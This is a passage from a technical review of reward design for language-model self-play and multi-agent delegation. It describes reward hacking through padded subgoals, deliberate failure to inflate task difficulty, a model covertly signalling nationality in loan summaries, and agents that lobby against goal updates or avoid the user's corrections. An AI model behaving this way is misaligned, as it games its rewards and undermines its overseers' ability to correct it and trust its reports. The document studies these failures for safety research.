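| R-Zero | 1 − 2 times the distance of a from ½ | Half the answers agreeing |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | 1 between the extremes, 0 otherwise | Any mixed result |

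All four rules give the proposer little or nothing for a task that the solver always gets right. They therefore remove the direct incentive to pad with file listings, as long as the solver does its best.

### How much the difficulty reward adds

All of these systems improved their models, but the solver might have improved by practising on any reasonable supply of tasks. Several papers compare a trained proposer with one that gets no training of its own. The table gives accuracy in percent. The Absolute Zero figures come from *CompassPlay*, which repeated Absolute Zero's training with and without the proposer's reward.

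| System and test | Before training | Proposer not trained | Proposer trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker-3B, mathematics | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker-8B, mathematics | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |
| Self-Questioning, multiplication | 79.1 | 93.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-Questioning, algebra | 44.0 | 56.3 | 60.0 |
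| Self-Questioning, programming | 32.0 | 34.3 | 39.1 |
| Absolute Zero, coding | 46.6 | 55.0 | 56.9 |
| Absolute Zero, mathematics | 40.5 | 48.0 | 47.7 |

Training the proposer usually helped, by up to five points, but on multiplication and in both Absolute Zero tests the solver got most of its improvement without that training. The benefit is clearest in R-Zero on the 4-billion-parameter model, but even there the difficulty formula may not be the cause. When Huang and colleagues removed only the repetition penalty, that model's average fell from 49.1 to 45.8, close to its score with an untrained proposer, so variety seems to have mattered at least as much as difficulty.

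Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested the formula directly by replacing the 1 − s reward in Absolute Zero with R-Zero's reward, which peaks at one half. Final validation accuracy fell by 2 percent. They conclude that R-Zero's gains came from other parts of the system. They studied only one self-play system, with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. In *CompassPlay*, repeated runs of Absolute Zero typically differed by about a point. The test is therefore weak evidence that aiming for one half is worse, but it counts against the idea that theory has found the best target.

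Wei and colleagues also tried dropping the solve rate from the reward, giving the proposer 1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any other. This worked almost as well. They suggest that a proposer learns little about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number based on eight attempts, and that tasks outside the ideal range don't harm the solver, though they waste some of its time. The proposer's instructions did make a visible difference. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the proposer tended to make trivial one-line changes, and the solver learned less than when the prompt asked for substantial pieces of code to be removed.

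### Paying for what a task teaches

Two tasks with the same solve rate can teach a solver very different things. *CompassPlay*, from September 2026, therefore rewards the proposer for the direction in which a task would move the solver. In training, a gradient is a list of numbers that gives, for each of the model's parameters, how a small change would affect its error. The method computes one gradient, g, from a correct solution to the proposed task, and another, h, from correct solutions to a set of reference problems. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

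(g · h) / (|g| |h|)

This is 1 if training on the task would push the solver in exactly the direction that reduces its error on the reference problems, and −1 if it would push the solver in the opposite direction. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients keeps the proposer from raising its reward just by finding tasks that produce large changes. In single runs, leaving out that division lowered accuracy by about two points on coding and three on mathematics. Tasks that the solver always or never gets right still earn no reward of this kind.

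The main experiment used the coding tasks from Absolute Zero, with 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw as the reference. Averaged over three runs, the new reward beat 1 − s by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. Some of the advantage in mathematics is expected because the reference problems were mathematical. Computing the gradients also increased the compute for a full run from 71 to 95 GPU-hours. When both rewards were given 69 GPU-hours, the lead was about one point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

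A second experiment, in theorem proving, produced a failure much like padding. The proposer saw a theorem the solver had already proved, then had to invent a related one. The reference gradient came from the proof of the original theorem, so the easiest way to match it was to propose the same theorem again. After 75 rounds, 96 percent of the eligible proposals were near copies, many differing only in the names of theorems and variables. Under the reward 1 − s, copying had fallen below 1 percent by round 40.

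The remedy was to multiply the reward by 1 minus the share of wording that the new theorem had in common with the old one. Copying then stayed below 0.5 percent late in training. The solver took 93 rounds to reach the level that 1 − s reached in 150, and used 40 percent fewer GPU-hours. The final totals were close, at 2,031 and 2,010 theorems out of 3,323. Rewarding new wording alone did worse than 1 − s, so the gradient also helped. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

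### Tasks that are hard for the wrong reason

A solver can fail because a task is hard, is badly posed, or has no correct answer, and the solve rate does not distinguish between these causes. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, warn that a reward that peaks at a solve rate of one half often leads proposers to write ill-posed or unsolvable tasks, and they multiply the reward by a validity check. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) objects that R-Zero's reward captures "only how confused the solver is", which is a poor guide to whether a task would teach the solver to use tools.

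*Self-Questioning Language Models* includes an example among samples meant to show the proposer writing harder arithmetic. After 20 training steps, the proposer wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The answer is about 235.69, but the solver rounded the quotient, 3.69, down to 3 and answered 235. If most of the solver's attempts make the same mistake, training will reinforce the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't check whether the questions are reasonable.

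Their programming reward has a simpler weakness. A proposer could get full reward every time by writing a trivial problem with four correct tests and one wrong one, because a perfect solution would pass four of the five. They do not report that this happened.

R-Zero shows how quality can decline over a training run. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 200 of the proposer's questions at each of three stages. The share of questions on which its answer matched the solver's majority answer fell from 79 to 63 percent. Part of this fall is expected, because the questions get harder and majorities are less reliable on hard questions. Training eventually made every model they followed worse, and the 4-billion-parameter model dropped from 49.1 to 46.5 percent between steps 45 and 60. Wrong answers do not fully explain the decline, since a smaller model began to get worse when about 71 percent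 of its answers were right, while the larger one was still improving at 49 percent. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on its own output also makes a model lose variety and amplifies its biases.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a second term to the R-Zero reward that increases when several solvers disagree. This could identify questions that separate good methods from bad ones. But an ambiguous question would also make solvers disagree, so the extra term doesn't by itself distinguish deep questions from badly worded ones.

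Wei and colleagues describe how a very capable proposer could create tasks like the coin tosses in the running example. If it can write the tests, it can write one that passes at random with whatever probability earns the most reward. Requiring the test to give the same result every time does not prevent this, because the result could depend on a scrambled number computed from the solution's text. Each different solution would then pass or fail as if by chance. If the proposer can't change the tests, it could put the random behaviour in the program and make the whole program unreadable. The solver learns nothing from any of these tasks, however long it trains.

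A proposer with less freedom could still make one kind of task needlessly hard. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, the proposer can keep adding digits as the solver improves. It could also do the reverse of padding and gain by combining easy tasks into one that looks hard because the solver must complete them all. If the solver has an 80 percent chance of completing each of six independent tasks, it has a 26 percent chance of completing all six, which is almost exactly the target for the reward 1 − s.

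Wei and colleagues present these strategies as theoretical and don't report seeing them. Because the proposer's best strategy would leave the solver with nothing to learn, they recommend basing tasks on a wide range of real software and stopping self-play before the proposer finds that strategy. This means the method works best when the proposer does not fully optimise its reward.

### Failing on purpose

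An agent that attempts its own tasks can also change their measured difficulty. Suppose the designer pays the assistant −log p and estimates p from the assistant's record. If the assistant never fails at listing files, each listing earns nothing. If it deliberately fails 63 percent of the time, its record shows a success rate of 0.37, and each attempt earns 0.37 points on average. Over 31 hours it would earn about 114 points without fixing anything.

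In self-play, whether an agent gains by failing on purpose depends on the sum of the two roles' rewards. Under R-Zero's rewards, an agent that collected both would get 0 as proposer and 1 as solver for a task on which its answers always agreed. If it spoiled half of its answers, it would get 1 as proposer and an average of 0.5 as solver, a gain of half a point per task. In the software system, the solver gets 1 for a repair and −1 for a failure, which averages 2s − 1 at a success rate of s. Adding the proposer's 1 − 1.8s gives 0.2s, so the agent would still do slightly better by succeeding.

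Current training gives an agent little incentive to cooperate in this way, even when one network plays both roles. Absolute Zero, by Zhao and colleagues, rewards each response only for its own role and compares solver attempts with other solver attempts. Failing on purpose therefore counts against the solver, and the proposer's gain does not offset the loss. To cooperate, an agent would have to care about its total reward across both roles, as a reward-seeker might.

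R-Zero normally avoids the issue by using separate networks. When Huang and colleagues tried a single shared network, its accuracy peaked after the first round and then declined. Its majority answers were also less often correct. They suspect a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself, which is a different problem from failing on purpose. None of these experiments tested for deliberate failure, so we don't know how often it happens.

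### A bonus for honest targets

Economists met a version of this problem in factories. If a manager gets a bonus for meeting a target and has a say in setting it, the manager gains by asking for an easy one. Martin Weitzman analysed a Soviet answer to this in *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1976). The planners first set a tentative target T₀ and a basic bonus B₀. The manager then chooses a target T and later produces an output y. The bonus is

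B₀ + β(T − T₀) + α(y − T) if y is at least T

B₀ + β(T − T₀) − γ(T − y) if y is below T

where α is positive and smaller than β, and β is smaller than γ. A manager who raises the target by one unit gains β immediately. If output would have exceeded the old target anyway, the manager gives up only α, so it was worth asking for more. If output falls short, the manager loses γ, so it was not. A manager who knows what the factory can produce therefore does best by choosing exactly that amount.

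The table applies the scheme to the three repairs, with B₀ = T₀ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 1 and γ = 1.5. The middle column shows the bonus if the assistant is certain to fix exactly two faults. The last column shows the expected bonus if each repair succeeds with probability 0.6, as in the running example.

| Target chosen | Bonus for fixing two faults | Expected bonus when the result is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
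| 0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.20 |

In both cases, the assistant does best by setting an honest target of two. When the result is uncertain, the best target is roughly the one it has a (β − α)/(γ − α) chance of falling short of. That chance is one half here, so the assistant should name its median result. A designer who wanted more cautious targets could raise γ. The assistant has a reason to keep working after it reaches its target, because each further fault it fixes adds 0.5.

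This has one advantage over a creation fee. The designer doesn't need to know how hard the work is, because the agent reveals that by choosing its target. But the calculation treats the tentative target T₀ as fixed. If the planners base next year's T₀ on this year's output, the manager has a reason to produce less, much like a solver that fails on purpose to make its tasks look hard.

The scheme also assumes that planners can measure output in a unit that the manager can't inflate. For a factory, that might be tonnes of steel of a fixed grade. If the assistant's output were the number of completed subgoals, including ones it created, it could set an honest target of 310, list 310 files and collect a bonus of 310 without fixing anything.

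## Controlling who may add to the goal list

The assistant could collect a bonus for 310 file listings because its own additions counted as output. A designer who doesn't want to penalize such additions can instead control which list the score uses and who may change it. The list may change during the work, so an agent can judge its plans either by the list it has now or by the list it will have later.

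### Present goals and future goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether agents that can rewrite their own goals would choose to do so. In its example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and earns reward for winning. A bug lets the agent enter a command that replaces its goal with one that every situation satisfies completely. Whether the agent gains by entering the command depends on how it values the future.

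A hedonistic agent, in their terms, judges each future moment by the goals it will have at that moment. It gains by entering the command, because it will then be fully satisfied however the game goes. A realistic agent judges the whole future by its present goals and accounts for how new goals would change its behaviour. It predicts that it would play worse chess after the change, so it leaves its goal alone. An ignorant agent also uses its present goals, but assumes it will keep acting on them whatever it changes. It sees no difference between entering the command and not, so it may enter it by accident.

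Let u₀ be the agent's present utility function, which gives each course of events a value between 0 and 1, and let u₁, u₂ and so on be the functions it will have after each further step. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the events up to the end of each step, the agents add up the following:

Hedonistic: u₁(h₁) + γu₂(h₂) + γ²u₃(h₃) + …

Realistic and ignorant: u₀(h₁) + γu₀(h₂) + γ²u₀(h₃) + …

The realistic and ignorant agents differ only in the events they predict.

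Suppose the assistant in the running example starts with the three repairs on its list and considers adding 310 file listings. If it added them, it would spend all 31 hours on the listings.

| How the assistant judges its plans | Leave the list alone | Add 310 file listings |
|---|---|---|
| By its future list (hedonistic) | 1.8 | 310 |
| By its present list, expecting to follow the new one (realistic) | 1.8 | 0 |
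| By its present list, expecting to carry on as before (ignorant) | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The hedonistic assistant adds the listings, and would score even higher by adding subgoals that are already true and take no time. The realistic assistant doesn't add them. The ignorant assistant has no preference, but if it happens to add them, it uses the longer list at its next decision and drops every repair.

Everitt and colleagues warn that ordinary reinforcement learning creates the hedonistic incentive because it scores each step by the goals in force at the time. A designer can remove that incentive by scoring every step by the initial goal list.

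A realistic agent can still create useful subgoals. Writing a test that makes a repair more likely to succeed raises the agent's expected score on the current goal list, while listing files does not. The agent can use its own predictions to tell the two apart, so nobody has to write a rule that defines a useful subgoal.

### What the result assumes

The main theorem in the 2016 paper by Everitt and colleagues states that if a realistic agent's first policy is the best one by its original goals, any policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by those goals. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for an agent that changes itself only when it expects a strict gain. The 2016 theorem also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

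The theorem assumes that changing the goals has no other effect on the world. If the user gave more time to assistants with longer lists, a realistic assistant would have a reason to add file listings, because it could use the extra time for repairs. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions change its goals. It covers only changes to the goals themselves, so the chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports who won.

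Perfect decision-making turns out to be the most fragile assumption. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied an agent whose choices can each fall short of the best by a small amount ε. After t steps in which it could modify itself, the future value it has lost can be as large as

ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ)

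apart from a constant factor. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this starts at 0.01 and reaches 10, which is everything the agent could have gained, by step 67. Discounting causes the growth. A change that will do great harm much later looks almost harmless now, so a nearly perfect agent may accept it.

Slightly wrong goals, beliefs or discounting are less dangerous, because if the agent optimises perfectly, the ability to modify itself doesn't increase the most it can lose. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that many imperfect agents would do better. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on an agent's own restraint if it edits its goals many times over a long job.

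An agent that protects its present goals also protects any mistakes in them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function initially favours rocks. Walking past the user corrects the function, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles.

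An ordinary agent sets both rewards to positive and collects everything. A realistic agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that ignores the effects of future changes neither avoids the user nor seeks out the tiles, and gathers diamonds as intended. People can correct this agent because it ignores those effects, which is also what made accidents possible in the chess example.

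Designers therefore have to decide whether protecting the list from accidents matters more than letting users change it. If the user sent a message to replace one of the three repairs with a more urgent one, a realistic assistant would have a reason not to read it, because the change would lower its score under its current list.

### Freezing the list

The simplest practical constraint is to freeze the list before work begins, so that the assistant earns nothing by padding the list or splitting items. This doesn't help if the assistant drafted the list, because it could have padded it beforehand. An assistant that only advises on the list could still steer the user towards easy faults.

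Freezing the goal list also blocks subgoals that nobody could have foreseen. If one fault turns out to be two, the assistant earns nothing for finding and fixing the second. It also loses the partial credit that would help it learn long tasks.

Self-play gives some idea of how much less an agent improves when its supply of tasks stops adapting. In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model as both a proposer, which writes questions that require searching a copy of Wikipedia, and a solver, which answers them. Before training, the model averaged 41.5 percent on seven benchmarks. It reached 44.2 percent when only the solver learned and 49.5 percent when the proposer learned too. With a fixed proposer, the solver soon succeeded on about 90 percent of its tasks, and its scores on two benchmarks rose and then fell.

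In *Skill Self-Play*, Huang and colleagues found a smaller loss from fixing the proposer. Training raised a model's average on tool-use benchmarks from 60.2 to 66.7 percent, but only to 64.6 percent with a fixed proposer. A fixed proposer can still write new tasks, so these experiments probably understate the loss from a completely fixed list.

### Setting a quota

A quota lets the agent add subgoals but limits how many. With a quota of ten, the assistant can fill its spare hour with file listings and still attempt every repair. With a quota of eleven, it gains by dropping a repair worth 0.6 points on average to make room for another listing worth 1. If it had only 30 hours, even a quota of one would give it a reason to drop a repair. The harm is limited because, with a quota of 100 or less, the assistant never gains by dropping more than one repair.

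Like a creation fee, a quota favours easy subgoals over useful but uncertain ones and encourages the agent to merge steps. To set a quota, the designer needs to know roughly how many subgoals a job requires, as Deveci and colleagues did when they limited answers to twice the size of a known solution. If the designer relies on the agent's estimate, the agent gains by overstating the number.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which limiting the number of goals wasn't enough to prevent reward hacking. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to solve it. Its reward depended on the share of those tests the code passed. Another model checked that each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem.

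Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, for example by making every test expect the same output. Its reward rose, but its code did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. The model had no reason to write more than ten tests, so it made the ten easier.

### Asking someone else to approve

Farquhar and colleagues prevented this without changing the checks or the rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the test-writing step credit for the reward that the code earns afterwards, which rewards writing easy tests. Their method, MONA, trains each step only on its own immediate reward, which can include an approver's estimate of how useful the step will be later. In this experiment, the check on the tests served as the approval.

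With this change, the model earned less measured reward, but its code did better on the unseen tests. The result held across ten training runs. The researchers had instructed the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training, and they think this may have affected what it learned.

In the running example, the assistant's reward for adding a file listing to the goal list would not include the point it will earn for the listing six minutes later. The reward would depend only on what the approver thinks the addition is worth. This blocks padding as long as the approver can recognise it, but it also blocks useful subgoals whose value the approver can't see. An approver would probably have discouraged the move Farquhar and colleagues give as an example, which the Go program AlphaGo played and which baffled top players but later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues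 don't recommend the method for current systems, where they would first improve monitoring.

The agent can still gain by making a bad proposal look good. Farquhar and colleagues also found that basing approval on results brings the original problem back. In another experiment, a model had to summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decide on each loan from the summary. Nationality perfectly predicted the right decision in the data, so the model could raise its reward by covertly conveying nationality in the summary.

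When a model rated the summaries under MONA, nationality didn't affect the decisions. The researchers then replaced that rating with the result a fixed copy of the decision-maker got from each summary. The model writing the summaries learned to signal nationality through a more positive or negative tone, and the copy's decisions began to depend on nationality. An agent could exploit an approver in the same way if the approver judged subgoals by how many points they later bring in.

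An agent may also try to influence which goals people choose. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes a simulated agent that runs a car factory and whose goals people can update. At first, each petrol car is worth 2 points and each electric car 1. After the agent's sixth step, people plan to make petrol cars worth −2.

At each step, the agent can either build ten cars or build nine petrol cars and lobby to delay the update. Lobbying reduces its score for that step from 20 points to 18, but after the update it can earn only 10 per step. With enough lobbying power, the agent delayed the update for the whole simulation.

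Holtman removed this incentive with a balancing term. When the goals change, the agent receives the future reward it expected under the old goals minus what it expects under the new ones. With this term, the simulated agent never lobbied at any of the eight levels of lobbying power. The same term would stop the assistant from gaining by persuading the user to accept file listings as a goal. At the start of the job, adding that goal would raise the assistant's expected score from 1.8 to 310, so the term would subtract 308.2.

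If the user accepted the listings anyway, the assistant would still abandon the repairs. The balancing term makes the agent indifferent to changes but doesn't ensure that they are wise. Holtman also notes that an agent might take apart the terminal people use to update its goals, simply because it needs the parts.

In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues describe another way to deal with persuasion. The designer scores the agent against the goals the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. The agent then gains nothing by talking the user into easy subgoals, because its score depends on what the user would have approved without that conversation. The difficulty is that someone, or the agent itself, has to predict what the user would have approved.

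### An admission test in self-play

A self-play proposer writes far more tasks than people could approve, so a program usually has to filter them. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this filtering matters compared with the choice of reward.

One language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, was trained as both proposer and solver. The proposer wrote a Python program and an input, and the solver predicted what the program would print. An admission test, called a data gate, ran each program twice and admitted the task to the training pool only if both runs succeeded and gave the same output. With the gate off, every task in a readable format entered the pool.

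The researchers rewarded the solver's answers in one of two ways. The first gave an answer 1 if it matched the program's true output. The second gave an answer the share of the solver's 16 answers that agreed with it, whether or not they were right. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, and the researchers measured failure against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

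They ran the same experiment with a small artificial language in which every valid expression gives exactly one whole number. Its gate required an expression to return a value for each of the 25 pairs of inputs between −2 and 2. The next table gives the percentage accuracy of all seven configurations.

| Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
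|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outputs | True outputs | On | 71 | 61 |
| True outputs | Agreement | On | 67 | 63 |
| Claimed outputs | Agreement | On | 67 | 60 |
| True outputs | True outputs | Off | 0.2 | 50 |
| Claimed outputs | True outputs | Off | 0.6 | 58 |
| True outputs | Agreement | Off | 0.2 | 38 |
| Claimed outputs | Agreement | Off | 0.7 | 18 |

Before training, the model scored about 14 percent on the Python task and 53 percent on the artificial language. On Python, every configuration with the gate improved and every one without it collapsed. The researchers saw the same pattern when they tested the models on working out a program's input and on writing code.

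When the solver's reward depended on agreement among its answers, the answers converged on the same wrong one. After about 200 training steps on Python, they agreed almost completely and were almost never right. The models didn't collapse towards trivial tasks, and this failure resembles fooling a success test more than padding the goal list.

When the solver's reward depended on true outputs, the pool filled with programs that had no single true output, such as those that relied on Python's built-in randomisation or on side effects. The solver learns very little from having its answers checked against one run of such a program.

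Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability under every reward they tried, and that no reward is enough without one. The second claim is weaker for the artificial language, where solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed close to their starting accuracy without a gate because the language itself rules out ambiguous tasks. Each score in that column comes from 150 test problems, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the falls to 38 and 18 percent are too large to be explained that way.

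### Why true answers made the collapse faster

With the gate off and a solver rewarded for agreement, the Python run collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used true outputs, which seems paradoxical. Pu and colleagues explain that such a proposer concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, where the solver can most easily settle on a shared answer. The solver's reward doesn't require that answer to be correct, so better tasks only help it reach agreement faster.

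This explanation is incomplete, because the same pair of rewards reached 67 percent with the gate on, when all the tasks are clean. Some bad tasks must therefore also be in the pool for the solver to settle on wrong answers. The paradox also concerns only the speed of the collapse, since both Python runs ended near zero. On the artificial language, the run whose proposer used true outputs finished at 38 percent, compared with 18 percent for the other run.

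### A leaky gate and a shrinking pool

Pu and colleagues also let some of the rejected tasks through, basing the proposer's reward on claimed outputs and the solver's on agreement. Admitting 5 percent of these tasks lowered test accuracy only from 67.4 to 66.8 percent, but it widened the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training tasks from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was 65.1 percent when the gate admitted 20 percent of the bad tasks and fell to 0.4 percent when it admitted 40 percent. A broader average over several kinds of problem stayed slightly above its starting level even with 40 percent admitted, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

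In another run, they kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then began admitting 5 percent of the bad tasks. At step 500, accuracy was 48.1 percent, compared with 68.6 percent under a strict gate. Oddly, the same leak did little harm when it was present from the start, which suggests that results can vary considerably between runs.

With a strict gate, fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's outputs entered the task pool late in training, and learning stalled once the solver had used up the older tasks. Pu and colleagues attribute this more to a shortage of tasks at the right difficulty than to the gate, because letting a moderate share of rejected tasks through didn't increase the supply. They suggest adding tasks from outside.

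The gate wouldn't stop padding in the running example. A file listing runs without error and gives the same output twice, so every listing would pass. In self-play, the gate removes tasks without a definite answer, and the proposer's reward has to discourage trivial ones. The gate also blocks some legitimate programs, such as simulations that use random numbers or take longer than ten seconds.

A proposer could also get past this check. A program that prints one of two words at random gives the same output on two runs half the time. The tasks that Wei and colleagues warned about, whose results depend on a scrambled number, would pass every time because they are repeatable.

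### Checking that a task can be answered

The proposer in *Search Self-play* has a clearer reason to exploit the admission test. It receives an answer from a fixed set and searches for material to build a question around it. Simple rules reject questions that are empty or very short, that contain the answer, or that were written without searching. The solver must then answer the question correctly using only the documents the proposer found. Without this check, the proposer could earn reward by writing questions that nobody can answer.

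Lu and colleagues describe how a proposer could pass the check with a bad question. For example, after finding five biographies, it could ask which person was born first. This question is easy to answer from the five documents, but impossible for a solver that has to search without knowing which five people the question means.

They made this harder by mixing in unrelated documents. Average accuracy on simpler questions was 49.5 percent without the check, 58.5 percent with it, and 60.0 percent with four unrelated documents added. On questions that require several searches, the averages were 36.7, 38.2 and 41.6 percent, in the same order. Adding seven documents lowered accuracy on these questions to 35.9 percent, slightly worse than with no check, because the extra material confused the solver.

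*Skill Self-Play* starts from a library of skills, each with instructions for writing one kind of task. A task must have the right format and pass its skill's checks. The solver's most common answer must also match the proposer's. This last requirement removes many badly posed tasks, but it also rejects a sound task if the solver usually makes the same mistake on it.

Huang and colleagues handle trivial tasks separately, by removing any skill whose tasks have become too easy or too hard to earn the proposer much reward. The solver succeeded on about 57 percent of the admitted tasks written with skills, compared with 70 percent in ordinary self-play without skills. The agreement check may partly explain why ordinary self-play drifted towards easier tasks, since a solver's most common answer is more likely to be right on an easy task.

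## Agents that hand subtasks to copies of themselves

A self-play proposer writes practice tasks, but many agents also write subtasks during real work and hand them to other instances of the same language model. If an agent earns reward when another instance completes one of the agent's subtasks, it can raise its reward by writing easy subtasks.

The tasks form a tree, with the user's task as the root. The agent given this task can do it alone or create child agents, each with its own subtask, and those children can create their own. An end task is one whose agent creates no children. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a model builds such a tree by calling a Python function with a description of each subtask. The model decides how many children to create, what subtasks to give them, and whether to run them one at a time or in parallel. The researchers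 limit only the depth of the tree and the number of steps each agent may take.

Each child starts with an empty context window (the text a model can take in at once), so a tree of agents can work through material too long for one. The designer can often check the final result but has no answer key for a subtask that the agent has just invented.

### Kimi K2.5's three rewards

The orchestrator in Kimi K2.5 trained on this reward:

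λ₁ × (reward for starting sub-agents) + λ₂ × (finish rate) + (quality of the final result)

Kimi Team included the reward for starting sub-agents because orchestrators tended towards "serial collapse", doing all the work themselves. Orchestrators could also earn this reward by starting pointless sub-agents, so Kimi Team added the finish rate to prevent such spurious parallelism.

Rewarding the finish rate itself encourages easy subtasks. Suppose the assistant in the running example becomes an orchestrator and gives each of the three repairs to a sub-agent, with an expected finish rate of 0.6. If it starts another 97 sub-agents to list files, the expected rate rises to 0.988, which also raises its reward for starting sub-agents. Rewarding the finish rate therefore discourages only subtasks that can't be completed, even if the others are pointless.

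Kimi Team kept the sub-agents fixed and trained only the orchestrator, which made training more stable and made it easier to tell which decisions deserved credit. As a result, the orchestrator could raise the finish rate only by writing clearer or easier subtasks, not by making its sub-agents more capable.

Kimi Team also limited the number of critical steps in each attempt. At each stage, these are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step and three sub-agents then work in parallel for 20 steps each, the stage counts as 21 critical steps. Kimi Team point out that more subtasks help under this measure only if they shorten the slowest branch. But pointless subtasks don't add to the count if they run alongside a longer one. For example, adding 50 sub-agents that take one step each would leave the count at 21.

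Once λ₁ and λ₂ have faded to zero, padding no longer earns any reward. The orchestrator may keep creating pointless sub-agents anyway, because they lower its remaining reward only if they slow the work or their reports confuse it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* notes that Kimi Team have not disclosed how quickly the weights fall. It argues that an orchestrator will eventually exploit any reward that gets it to delegate early in training.

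Delegation helped the finished model. On searches that gather many items, its score rose from 72.8 percent with a single agent to 79.0 percent with sub-agents, and it worked up to 4.5 times faster. Accuracy and the average amount of parallel work rose together during training. These figures don't measure how many subtasks were unnecessary or how much the finish rate helped prevent padding.

### Padding when successful children are counted

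In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, from May 2026, every agent in the tree earns reward by the same rule. If an agent has k children, its reward is

R = s + λ(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ)/k

Here s measures the agent's success at its own task, from 0 to 1, and s₁ to sₖ measure its children's success at theirs. The second part is a delegation bonus, which is zero for an agent with no children. Gandhi and colleagues used the children's success rate instead of the number of successes so that an agent could not increase its bonus just by creating more children.

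They tested this choice in TextCraft-Synth, a crafting game in which an agent has to make an item from ingredients that may themselves need crafting. With λ = 0.4, they trained one model with the success rate as its bonus and another with the number of successful children. When the bonus is the number of successful children, three successes earn the parent 1.2 points, more than the 1 point it gets for completing its task.

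The model trained on the count began launching many sub-agents on easy, unnecessary subtasks. The number of sub-agents and the time per training step grew out of control, and success at the assigned task fell sharply after step 40. Training on the success rate stayed stable. This is direct evidence of padding and crowding out in an agent that wrote its own subtasks and was scored on their sum. The runs lasted only 50 steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether the success rate would cause problems in a longer run.

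Other systems have safeguards against padding, which is weaker evidence because it shows only that their designers expected the problem. Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Agentic Organization*, trained an organiser to divide a question among workers, with a reward for accuracy and a smaller one for keeping workers busy. If η is the average number of busy workers and c is the number of agents available, including the organiser, the smaller reward is proportional to

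min(η/c, τ)/τ

The threshold τ caps what the organiser can gain. With four agents and τ = 0.5, the organiser earns the full amount when an average of two workers are busy, and a third adds nothing. Chi and colleagues included the cap because keeping workers busy is usually easier than finding the right answer. The organiser could still earn the full amount by giving two workers pointless tasks.

Wasteful delegation also occurs in finished products, though its cause is harder to establish. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a test in which Kimi Code, a coding tool from the makers of Kimi K2.5, had to rebuild a program that highlights log files. It started 17 sub-agents to investigate how the original behaved and none to write the replacement. The main agent waited for their reports and was still planning when the run ended, and the result passed 0 of 785 tests.

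If all 17 sub-agents completed their investigations, this run's finish rate was 100%. But the investigations were relevant to the task, and bad planning could explain the failure just as well as a reward for subtasks could.

### What one easy child can still earn

Averaging limits the bonus but still favours easy children, as the section on dividing by the number of subgoals showed. The next table applies the delegation bonus to the running example, with λ = 0.4.

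| What the parent delegates | Expected success rate of the children | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0 |
| Three repairs | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Three repairs and seven file listings | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| One file listing | 1.00 | 0.40 |

A parent that gives one child a trivial subtask earns the full 0.4 even if it fails its own task. It gains 0.16 by delegating a file listing instead of the three repairs, so it would delegate the listing even if that lowered its own chance of success by up to 16 percentage points. A parent that could easily do the whole job alone also gains 0.4 by creating a child it doesn't need.

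The bonus matters most on tasks that the model almost never completes. Gandhi and colleagues compare each agent's reward with the average reward of the root agents in other attempts at the same task. If every attempt fails, the root agents' rewards differ only because of their bonuses. Suppose one root agent delegates a file listing and gets a bonus of 0.4, while the others each delegate three repairs and get 0.13 because only one repair succeeds. Training then reinforces delegating the file listing.

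### Switching the bonus off

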